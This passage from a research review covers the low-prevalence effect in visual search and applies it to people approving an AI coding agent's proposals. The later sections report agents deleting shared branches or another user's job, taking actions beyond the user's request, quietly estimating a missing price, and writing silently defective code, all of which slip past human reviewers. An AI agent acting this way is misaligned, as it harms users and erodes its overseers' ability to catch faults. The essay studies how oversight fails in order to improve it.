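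That small effect lets us estimate roughly how many past trials people take into account. The slope was also 2.8 milliseconds per percentage point in the baggage search at 50% prevalence, although it was not statistically reliable there. Across the three blocks, "absent" times rose by an average of 17.5 milliseconds per percentage point. If people weight all the trials they remember equally, the last ten carry about 16% of the weight (2.8 / 17.5), so people average over about 63 trials. The estimate is about 26 trials using only the two lower prevalences, and about 99 using only the two higher ones.

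Wolfe and Van Wert had reached a similar figure in 2010 using a different method. They estimated that people average over about four dozen trials, based on how long people's criteria and search times lagged behind a slowly varying prevalence. Ishibashi and colleagues consider this plausible but doubt that the window is fixed. They think it more likely that each trial most strongly influences the next few, and that its influence then fades.

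Averaging over so few trials would make low prevalences hard to tell apart. At 2% prevalence, 38% of runs of 48 trials contain no target, and in breast screening about 85% would. An observer who relied only on this average would often search as if there were no targets.

### Cues about the next trial

People who have recently seen few targets normally also expect few, so most experiments cannot separate experience from expectation. Ishibashi and colleagues separated them in a second experiment with 15 new people, in which a symbol before each bag indicated how likely it was to contain a weapon. In one block, one symbol meant 50% and the other 6%, and the overall prevalence was 20%. In another, the symbols meant 50% and 94%, and the overall prevalence was 80%. In a third, both meant 50%. People had to work out the meanings themselves, and mostly did, estimating 13% for the 6% symbol, for example,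 and 88% for the 94% symbol.

People gave up sooner after the 6% cue than after the 50% cue, and later after the 94% cue. But their experience of the block still affected how long they searched. After a 50% cue, a weapon was equally likely in every block, yet people searched longer in the 80% block than in the 50% block.

The cue had no reliable effect on misses. Ishibashi and colleagues recount that Lau and Huang found the same combination of results in 2010. In that study, the background colour indicated whether the chance of a target was 10% or 50%. The colour changed how long people took to answer "absent", but their misses depended on the overall prevalence, even in experiments where the colour was always valid.

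An explicit expectation may change the quitting threshold more than the item-level criterion, as the multiple-decision model allows. However, people who stop searching sooner should also miss more targets, so a change in the quitting threshold alone does not explain why misses stayed the same. The effect on misses may have been too small to detect. In the 20% block, each person saw at most 12 weapons after the 6% cue, so a single miss changed that person's miss rate by at least eight percentage points. Alternatively, after a cue that signaled a target, people may have hesitated longer without inspecting more of the bag.

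### Seeing a target often and expecting to see it

When targets are rare, people also get less practice recognising them. Someone who has just found several red Ts is quicker to recognise another, whether or not they expect one. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, tried to separate this benefit of repetition from the effect of expectation.

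Sixteen people searched for a coloured T among 16 shapes while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The displays alternated strictly between 95% and 5% prevalence, so people could learn that every other display would probably contain no T. For one group, the T had the same colour throughout, so finding it in the high-prevalence displays gave them practice for the low-prevalence ones. For the other group, the T in the low-prevalence displays had its own colour, which they seldom saw.

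| Effect of low prevalence | Same colour | Different colours |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer "absent" correctly | 5% shorter | 20% shorter |
| Odds of reporting a target after looking at it | 63% lower | 88% lower |
| Time from looking at a target to reporting it | No reliable change | Longer |

The percentages are conversions from the published statistical models. Low prevalence did not affect how soon people's eyes reached the target in either group. But even people with plenty of practice with the target often looked at it and failed to report it when they did not expect one on that display. On the model's scale, the effect on reporting was about twice as large in the group with different colours, so Godwin and colleagues suggest that repetition and expectation may contribute about equally.

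This division is rough, because it compares two small groups and each person saw only about 16 rare targets. The different-colour group also had to switch between colours on every display, which may have made the task harder in other ways. Still, expectation probably affects more than the quitting threshold, because in the single-colour group it hardly shortened the search but clearly made people less likely to report a target they had looked at.

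### When a rare category grows wider

In 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed people one dot at a time, with colours ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Over the session, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change. It seemed to contradict the literature on rare targets because the shift was liberal, whereas observers usually become more conservative when targets are rare.

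Their participants received no feedback on their answers, while most search experiments gave it on every trial. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether this difference mattered. They analysed data from 51 people who judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In both conditions, half of the first 200 dots were blue, then the share dropped to 10% without warning.

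After the drop in prevalence, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more dots blue if they didn't. Sensitivity hardly changed in either condition. A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded, found the same conservative shift with feedback. Without feedback, the shift was liberal only for people who had not yet done the feedback condition. Those who had already done it kept answering much as they had at the end of that condition.

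Lyu and colleagues explain the two effects by what people can monitor. Feedback lets them monitor their errors. Suppose an observer with a d′ of 2.5 and a criterion of 0 misjudges 11% of targets and 11% of non-targets. At 50% prevalence, misses and false alarms are equally common. At 10% prevalence, the observer makes nine false alarms for every miss, and may conclude that they are answering "present" too readily. Raising the criterion to about 0.63 would make the two errors equally common again. The criterion that minimises errors is higher, at 0.88, so a habit of balancing errors could help explain why real observers shift their criterion less than is optimal.

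Without feedback, people can monitor only their own answers. Someone who used to call half of the dots blue and now seldom does may suspect they have become too strict and start calling doubtful dots blue. People do not compensate fully, however. To keep calling half of the dots blue at 10% prevalence, the same observer would need a c of about −1.1 and would call 44% of the non-blue dots blue.

### Road hazards and blood cells

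Later experiments repeated the comparison with more realistic images. In most of them, removing feedback greatly weakened the conservative shift but did not turn it into a liberal one.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed drivers dashboard camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each one contained a hazard that required a response, such as a pedestrian in the road. Separate groups of 16 received feedback after every answer, only after a miss, or not at all.

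| Feedback | Missed at 50% | Missed at 4% | c at 50% | c at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every answer | 18% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Only after a miss | 16% | 26% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None | 24% | 27% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Without feedback, neither misses nor the criterion changed significantly, although the instructions had told people that hazards would be relatively rare. The results from the group that received feedback only after misses fit the idea that people try to balance their errors. This group heard only about errors that call for a more liberal criterion, and its criterion was more liberal than the full-feedback group's at both prevalences. Its criterion still became more conservative when hazards were rare, perhaps because people then received only about five messages about misses in a session, compared with about 35 at 50% prevalence.

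In another experiment, people missed 57% of hazards at 1% prevalence and 37% at 10%. Warning participants that people often miss rare events made no reliable difference, but each person saw only five hazards at 1% prevalence, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

The null result without feedback is also inconclusive because each group had only 16 people. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the same answers using ratings from 48 other drivers, who had scored the danger in each clip from 0 to 1. From these ratings, Song and Wolfe estimated how dangerous a clip had to be for people to report a hazard half the time. With full feedback, this threshold was 0.30 higher when hazards were rare. Without feedback, it was 0.13 higher, which was still statistically significant. This more sensitive analysis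 suggests that some of the conservative shift remains without feedback.

In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) showed 25 novices and 21 medical professionals single white blood cells and asked whether each was an abnormal blast cell, as in Trueblood's earlier experiments. The share of blasts fell from 50% to 20% without warning. With feedback, both groups became more conservative, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, the average criterion became slightly more liberal in most cases, but neither group's change was significant.

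Professionals who began without feedback were already conservative at 50% prevalence, with a c of 0.37, whereas the novices started near 0. The professionals may have expected fewer blasts because blasts are probably less common in their work, though the researchers did not know the actual rate there.

Results for faces and fingerprints are similarly mixed. Of three face-matching studies that Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe review, one found a liberal shift without feedback, one a small liberal shift and one no significant change. The last of these, *You shall not pass*, tested fake-ID checks at three levels of feedback and three prevalences, and interprets its results as a criterion shift that feedback magnifies. Fingerprint examiners became conservative with feedback but did not shift without it. For visual search, the 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues also found larger conservative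 shifts in experiments with trial-by-trial feedback.

A liberal shift may depend on how clear the category is. The boundary between blue and purple is vague, so people who seldom answer "blue" have reason to wonder whether they have put it in the right place. The letter T is clearly defined, so its rarity gives them no such reason. Blood cells and road hazards fall somewhere in between, which might explain why people who judged them without feedback hardly moved their criterion in either direction.

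### How long the effect of feedback lasts

Feedback can affect people's answers long after it stops. In the blood-cell experiment, novices who began with feedback ended that condition at 20% prevalence, then judged 120 cells without feedback at 50% prevalence. Their average criterion (c) in those trials was still 0.89, and it was no lower in the last 60 than in the first 60. An observer who could average over the previous four dozen trials should have noticed that blasts had become common.

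Wolfe (2022) found the same persistence on a larger scale in *How one block of trials influences the next*. People used a phone app to classify photographs of skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles, in blocks of 80 images. Melanomas made up 20% or 50% of each block, and the app gave feedback on either every answer or none. The main analysis covered 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks.

People were more conservative in the block after one with feedback at 20% prevalence, and more liberal after one with feedback at 50%. Blocks without feedback had no clear influence on the next. The effects were small to moderate, but they did not fade over the second block, and they remained when Wolfe considered only pairs of blocks more than two hours apart, some of which were days apart. Wolfe compares the effect to education, and suggests that the prevalence used in training could influence a screener's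 criterion long after the training ends.

A window of a few dozen trials cannot explain an effect that lasts for days. Both findings can be true if people learn a lasting standard from feedback and also make smaller adjustments as they go. The estimate of four dozen trials is uncertain, since Wolfe's later paper gives a figure of two or three dozen for the same experiment.

Learning how rare targets are also depends on whether people can recognise one without help. Someone who finds a gun usually knows that it is a gun, so each find provides feedback about how common guns are. A novice who calls a cell a blast learns nothing about how common blasts are unless somebody confirms the answer.

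### False reports of missed targets

If people become conservative because they rarely hear of a miss, telling them they have missed more targets should make them less conservative. Schwark and colleagues tested this in a letter search in 2012. On 20% of target-free trials, they falsely told participants that they had missed a target. Participants then missed fewer real targets but raised more false alarms. Participants also earned and lost points for their answers, which may have contributed to the change.

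Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested false feedback without points. Sixty people with no medical training searched 500 mammograms, of which 4% contained a cancer. After each block, some read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they themselves were missing about 40%. Others read that they were missing about 16%. A control group received no feedback.

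People who thought they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than the control group, raised more false alarms and took longer to answer "absent". Their criterion was more liberal, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Flattering feedback made no difference. Four short messages over a session were enough to change how people searched, even without information about which answers were wrong.

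In a second experiment, people also read that they made too many errors on cancer-free images. They again made more false alarms than the control group, although this message should have discouraged them, and this time they did not miss significantly fewer cancers. Perhaps the message about misses seemed more urgent, or people did not realise that "error rates for absent trials" meant false alarms.

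Kunar and colleagues tested only low prevalence in these experiments. Their results show that false feedback can reduce misses of rare targets. They don't show that it makes people less sensitive to rarity, because it might reduce misses of common targets just as much. False feedback also works only while people believe it.

Motivating people with a pledge had a different effect. In a letter search at 4% prevalence, people who signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer targets than people who did not. Their d′ was higher, but c did not change significantly. This would be expected if they searched more of each display, though they were not reliably slower to answer "absent". The pledge did not help in the mammogram search.

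### Whether feedback changes the item-level criterion, the quitting threshold or both

Feedback clearly changes how people judge single items. Stopping a search early cannot explain its effects in these studies, because the dots, shapes, blood cells and skin lesions appeared one at a time and the road clips were too short to allow it.

Cox ran the closest test of whether feedback also affects the quitting threshold in search tasks. In one experiment, 106 people searched for a T among Ls with feedback. They missed more targets and answered "absent" sooner when prevalence was 20% than when it was 80%. In a second experiment, 98 people did the same task without feedback, and prevalence had no reliable effect on misses or on how quickly they answered "absent". They did make more false alarms at 20%, either because they accepted weaker evidence or because they suspected they had missed something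 and guessed.

The simplest reading is that feedback affects both the criterion and when people stop searching. This reading agrees with Chun and Wolfe's rule, in which people search for less time after each confirmed "absent" answer and for more time after learning of a miss. The slower "absent" answers after false reports of missed cancers loosely fit the same rule.

But feedback is not necessary for either change. Goodhew and Edwards's online gun search produced shorter searches and more misses without feedback in the main trials, though the instructions had told people whether guns would be rare, and guns are easy to recognise. Trueblood's earlier blood-cell experiments also produced a conservative shift without trial-by-trial feedback, because people learned the prevalence before each block. Feedback may therefore matter mainly when people don't already know that targets are rare. The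 road-hazard experiment doesn't fit this view well, since its participants knew that hazards were rare and still shifted very little without feedback. However, they had been told only that hazards were "relatively rare", and they had just practised at 50% prevalence.

Response times are also weaker evidence about the quitting threshold than they appear. In Wolfe's skin-lesion task, each image showed a single lesion, so there was nothing to search. People still answered 76 milliseconds faster at low prevalence with feedback and 24 milliseconds faster without it. Feedback may likewise shorten a letter search by speeding up the rejection of each letter.

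Feedback experiments so far have relied on answers and response times. These measures show that feedback strengthens the low-prevalence effect, but not how much of the increase comes from a criterion shift and how much from ending searches early. Eye tracking could separate the two if researchers varied both prevalence and feedback in the same search task.

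## Which mechanism governs quick approval of routine-looking proposals?

Supervising an AI coding agent is in some ways like screening bags. The agent writes software and takes actions for a developer, and it often asks the developer's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, and a harmful one can look much like the rest.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent issued a command to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

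### Approval as a search for faults

The terms used for visual search carry over to this task.

| Visual search | Reviewing an agent's proposals |
|---|---|
| Target | A faulty or harmful proposal |
| Prevalence | The share of proposals that are faulty or harmful |
| Answering "absent" | Approving |
| Answering "present" | Rejecting |
| Miss | Approving a harmful proposal |
| False alarm | Rejecting a harmless proposal |
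| Conservative shift | Approving more |
| Quitting threshold | The point at which a reviewer who has found no fault stops looking and approves |

Proposals differ in how much there is to search. A reviewer can take in a one-line command at once, like a photograph of a single blood cell, but has to search through a change to twelve files, like a packed suitcase. A reviewer might open four of the files, find nothing wrong and approve the change without seeing the fault in the ninth.

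Judging even a short command can require a search outside the approval prompt. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to delete a program's build files and rebuild it. The agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`, in two workspaces, but it is safe in one and harmful in the other. A reviewer who reads only the prompt cannot tell the two cases apart, however carefully they read. AI approvers that judged such commands by their text blocked both the dangerous ones and their safe counterparts.

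### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in its earlier article that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The same article reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do not approve everything by default.

An approval rate doesn't measure how often reviewers miss harmful commands. If 3% of commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 97% of all commands. Developers also reject some harmless proposals because they want the work done differently, which is probably more common with plans because they set out a whole approach. Neither article reports how long users take to decide, so neither has an equivalent of the target-absent response times that researchers use to study quitting in visual search.

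Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. These users have chosen to skip the search without knowing what the agent will propose.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the experiment measured. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

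Such a low detection rate is hard to explain by testers reading the command and demanding more evidence before rejecting it. If their d′ was 3.7, the same as in Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools, they would need a criterion (c) of about 2.95 to catch only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They would then reject fewer than one harmless command in a million. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, that criterion would be best only when about one command in 55,000 was dangerous.

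Testers may instead have approved the command without reading it, or read it without understanding what it would do. Or they may have understood it and not cared, because none of their own projects were at risk. This last possibility is compatible with a criterion shift, since an observer who loses nothing by a miss should approve everything.

The decline in the catch rate over the session doesn't identify the mechanism either. Each harmless prompt added evidence that dangerous ones were rare, but it also added time on task. Fatigue, a falling quitting threshold, a growing habit and a conservative criterion shift could all have caused the decline. Anthropic does not report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so d′ and c cannot be calculated.

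Developers' own accounts suggest that they approve many requests with little inspection. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. These developers review code carefully, so a general lack of diligence cannot explain their quick approvals.

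### What each explanation predicts

Three explanations could account for a quick approval of a harmful proposal:

- Under a **criterion shift**, the reviewer reads the faulty line but does not consider it suspicious enough to reject.
- Under **early quitting**, the reviewer looks through part of the proposal, finds nothing wrong and approves without reaching the faulty line.
- Under a **habitual response**, the reviewer approves as soon as the prompt appears, without inspecting it.

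Approving a proposal without inspecting it could be an extreme form of early quitting, with a quitting threshold of zero. It could also be an automatic reaction to a familiar dialogue box, which a change in incentives would affect differently. Researchers would have to plant known faults among real proposals and record what reviewers do before they answer to distinguish the two explanations.

| Record | Criterion shift | Early quitting | Habitual response |
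|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the reviewer opened the faulty part | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Time before approval | Long enough to read it | Too short to read everything | Very short, whatever the proposal's length |
| Which planted faults slip through | Mostly ambiguous ones | Mostly those in parts people inspect late | Obvious and ambiguous ones alike |
| Effect of a higher penalty for misses | More rejections after the same amount of reading | More reading | Little change until something interrupts the routine |

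The first record can be misread, because a file can be open on the screen while the reviewer looks elsewhere. Researchers would need an eye tracker to know whether the reviewer looked at the faulty line. Even then, a long look followed by approval could mean that the reviewer did not know enough to recognise the fault. Comparing the same reviewers when faults are rare and when they are common would separate ignorance from a criterion shift, since their knowledge should be the same in both conditions.

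An "undo" button would test for the kind of slips Fleck and Mitroff studied. A developer who notices the danger just as they press "approve" would use it at once, while one who never read the command would have no reason to.

### When checking is worth the time

Approving without a full check can be sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives an example in which a reviewer checks a brief containing nine financial figures. Each figure takes 3 minutes to look up, so checking all nine takes 27 minutes. If a wrong figure gets through, it costs 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Assuming that a full check finds every error, it pays when

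share of faulty briefs × 600 > 27

which is to say when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs are faulty. If the check found only half of the errors, the break-even rate would double to 9%.

By contrast, if a one-line command takes 10 seconds to read and a harmful one also wastes 10 hours, reading saves time on average unless fewer than one command in 3,600 is harmful. Even if reading revealed only a tenth of the harmful commands, it would save time if more than one in 360 were harmful. A developer who approves such commands unread must think that harm is very rare, very quick to undo or almost impossible to spot, or else is not weighing the risk against the reading time at all.

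Reviewers can also check part of a proposal. Lijo models this by assuming that a fault, if there is one, takes k minutes to find on average, and that t minutes of checking find it with a probability of 1 − e^(−t/k). Let p be the share of faulty proposals, L the minutes lost if a fault gets through and R the minutes needed to repair one that the reviewer finds. The expected saving from t minutes of checking is

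p × (L − R) × (1 − e^(−t/k)) − t

The reviewer should continue until another minute of checking saves no more than a minute. The best checking time is therefore k × ln(p/p₀), where p₀ = k/(L − R). If p is below p₀, the best checking time is zero. With Lijo's values of k = 5 minutes, L = 600 minutes and R = 10 minutes, p₀ is about 0.85%.

| Share of proposals that are faulty | Best checking time | Share of faults missed | Faults missed per 1,000 proposals |
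|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 3% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 8% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 42% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 5 |

This ideal reviewer shows a strong low-prevalence effect without any criterion shift. They recognise every fault they reach, but stop sooner when faults are rare. So a rising miss rate does not by itself indicate carelessness.

Lijo also ran an experiment with the nine-figure brief, using AI models as reviewers instead of people. They could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and the software counted the lookups. The instructions stated the costs and the share of faulty drafts. When the stated share was true, reviewers almost always checked either everything or nothing. Three-quarters checked nothing when 2% of drafts were faulty, about half checked every line at 5%, and all checked every line at 10% or more.

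In another condition, 30% of the drafts were faulty, but the AI reviewer was told 3%. It looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews and let through nine of the twelve wrong figures, whereas it let none through when it knew the true rate. A third group was told the false rate with a warning to treat it as unverified, and let through seven. Across the three groups, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it, and missed it in all 16 where they didn't.

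Believing that faults were rare therefore caused these AI reviewers to miss them only because they searched less. Lijo notes that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people and almost no data on misses when faults are truly rare. Its design would still suit human reviewers, because it varies the expected rate separately from the true one and records what the reviewer inspected. A test with people would also need more ambiguous faults, since a figure that plainly disagrees with a company's accounts leaves little room for a criterion shift.

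### What people overlook in an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the record of an agent's steps. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent operated a web browser, and its record contained screenshots and descriptions of its actions.

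In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of the participants noticed.

In the second study, participants used one of three kinds of summary to judge whether an agent's finished answer was correct. Two-thirds of the answers were wrong. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong ones with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text that cited screenshots and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process seemed reasonable. Some had not opened all the screenshots that supported a claim, as early quitting would predict, but others accepted the answer because they had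 seen evidence they considered sufficient.

The third study compared a new interface with the original one, and half of the answers shown were wrong. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They were more confident in those mistaken judgements with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the original.

| Answer and judgement | Time with original interface | Time with new interface |
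|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, rejected | 271 s | 230 s |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 252 s | 234 s |
| Correct answer, accepted | 208 s | 211 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer took about as long as those who rejected one, so haste does not explain these misses well. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. They may have searched for long enough but in the wrong places, like people in the letter experiments who looked first at items resembling the more common target. However, a timer encouraged participants to finish within five minutes, which may have made their times more similar.

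In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed the checking process in more detail. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python used a coding agent to complete six short coding tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two, it contained a "silent" defect that the checks did not catch. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

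Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the required check, for example by reading the code, running an example or questioning the agent. But many of these efforts could not have exposed the defect. In one billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

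| What happened with the 43 unresolved defects | Number | Nearest equivalent in visual search |
|---|---|---|
| Only the required check | 6 | Search error |
| Only general checks | 23 | Search error |
| Checks aimed at a different risk | 5 | Search error |
| Produced revealing evidence but did not recognise it | 5 | Identification error |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | None |

Of the 39 defects that participants failed to recognise, 34 (87%) therefore resemble search errors. The true share could be lower, because a participant may have read the faulty line and thought it looked right. That would be an identification error, but the record of tests and messages would not show it. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked participants' eyes, but they analysed general patterns of movement, such as fixations per minute, and not whether participants looked at the faulty line.

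Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference is consistent with early quitting, but it includes time spent repairing defects, so it overstates how much longer they searched. Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign that they had resolved the defect. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

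A recent failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Hollands found a similar burst of searching just after people found a target. The 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, so the comparison is fragile. Participants also fixed more silent defects in the second half of the study, after they had seen their earlier results. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better aimed, perhaps partly because of practice.

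Faults were common in all of these studies, so they do not demonstrate a low-prevalence effect. In the Python study, two-thirds of the agent's first versions were defective. People can evidently miss most of the subtle faults in an agent's work even when faults are frequent. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a similar result from medicine. Biro and colleagues planted errors in patient messages drafted by AI, and the reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

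### What happens when the rate of bad items changes

The closest evidence on changing rates comes from people who label images to train AI systems. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) first reanalysed students' answers from Trueblood's blood-cell experiments. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

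Taking the majority answer of seven students raised the miss rate further, because a majority will usually be wrong if each member is wrong more than half of the time. By the same logic, a rule that blocks a proposal only when most reviewers reject it would give little protection if each reviewer misses most of the faults.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells for every user. The other third determined the prizes, and users saw the correct answer after each response. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some users and 50% for others.

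When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, users missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the others. When 50% did, users missed fewer and raised more false alarms. Early quitting cannot explain this change, because each image showed a single cell. The change is good evidence that the rate of bad items among examples with feedback can alter how people judge items without feedback. But the experiment does not separate the effect of feedback from that of overall prevalence, because raising the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images to 50% also raised their share among all images from 20% to 30%.

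A company could do something similar by planting harmful proposals among an agent's real ones and telling reviewers when they miss one. The cell experiment suggests that reviewers would then reject more proposals, possibly including more of the harmless ones. It is unclear whether they would open more of each proposal.

None of these studies varied the share of harmful proposals shown to people who approve an agent's actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used a task close to the real one but kept the mix of actions fixed. The analysis covered 113 people without professional software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as purchases, messages and deletions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for.

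The published figures imply that people who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven actions. Another group first set rules that allowed, blocked or asked about each type of action. They mostly chose "ask", saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, and let through about 60%. If the number of prompts were the main cause of careless approval, the second group should have done better. But the two groups differed in other ways, and some people may have knowingly approved an unrequested action because they liked the idea.

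Yan's results also show that unwanted actions don't have to be rare to be approved often. Their prevalence was 39%, far higher than that of weapons in luggage.

### Trust and other differences from the laboratory

The strongest alternative explanation to both mechanisms is trust in the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent for long periods weakens the skills needed to supervise it well. They describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and cite research in which developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A developer who has approved the plan may see little reason to inspect the steps.

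Trusting an agent largely means believing that its faulty proposals are rare, so trust and prevalence partly overlap. Trust could therefore cause misses through either mechanism, by leading the reviewer to stop searching sooner or to interpret a doubtful line more charitably. Lijo's false error rate changed the AI reviewers' trust by changing how common they believed faults were. But trust can also depend on other things, such as an agent's confident tone. An experiment could separate the effects of trust and prevalence by giving people the same proposals at the same fault rate while varying what they know about the source.

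In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) made such a change with 32 software practitioners. The participants reviewed code written by people, but labels attributed some parts to an AI tool. They looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, although the length of their eye movements suggested that they read no more thoroughly. The label may have made them more cautious. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not score whether participants found them, so it is not known whether the extra time helped.

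In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of an action. If people do adjust their scrutiny to the stakes, their approvals are not purely habitual. However, Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Perhaps people who use agents heavily both hear of more incidents and approve more freely.

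Laboratory searches also differ from approval in how well the target is defined, which has little to do with trust. An observer looking for a T knows exactly what it looks like, whereas a fault in a proposal can take many forms. Expertise therefore matters more, and more time would not help a reviewer who cannot recognise the fault. In the Python study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

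Rejecting a proposal also tends to take more effort than approving it. In a laboratory, "present" and "absent" usually take one key press each, but a developer who rejects a proposal often has to explain what the agent should do instead. This extra effort should encourage quick approvals even if harmful proposals are not especially rare. The reverse arrangement reduced misses in Durgin and colleagues' key-press experiment.

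### Weighing the explanations

One argument against a criterion shift as the explanation is that prompt feedback strengthens such shifts, and approvers seldom find out quickly that they have approved something harmful. A deleted file or leaked password may go unnoticed for weeks.

The misleading feedback that approvers receive weakens this argument. They soon notice when they have rejected a harmless command, because the work stalls, but the agent usually carries on after they approve a harmful one. Someone trying to balance their errors would therefore see only false alarms and become more inclined to approve. The same feedback would also shorten searches. Under Chun and Wolfe's rule, if misses look like successes, the quitting threshold keeps falling until the reviewer inspects almost nothing.

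A better reason to favour early quitting as the explanation is that reviewers can leave so much material unopened. A criterion shift can affect only how people judge what they inspect. In a long proposal, most of the content may be in files, logs and screenshots that the reviewer never opens, and even a short command may depend on files outside the prompt. In the Python study, participants' actions suggest that they failed to produce the revealing evidence far more often than they failed to recognise it.

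The most plausible explanation for misses on short permission prompts is that reviewers approve them with little or no inspection. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and many developers say they approve actions without close review. For long proposals, incomplete or badly directed searches probably cause more misses than a stricter criterion does. A criterion shift is most likely to matter when the reviewer has read the relevant part but its meaning is ambiguous, as when someone has to classify a single blood cell.

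These conclusions about mechanism are inferences. Researchers have measured how often people approve, how many planted faults they catch and, in a few studies, which checks they make. They have not shown that making harmful proposals rarer causes approvers to miss a larger share of them, or recorded whether approvers looked at the harmful part.

An experiment could plant the same faults in 2% of proposals for one group of reviewers and 20% for another, and track what each group reads. If the first group missed a larger share of the faults but looked at the faulty lines just as often and for just as long, early quitting would not explain the extra misses.
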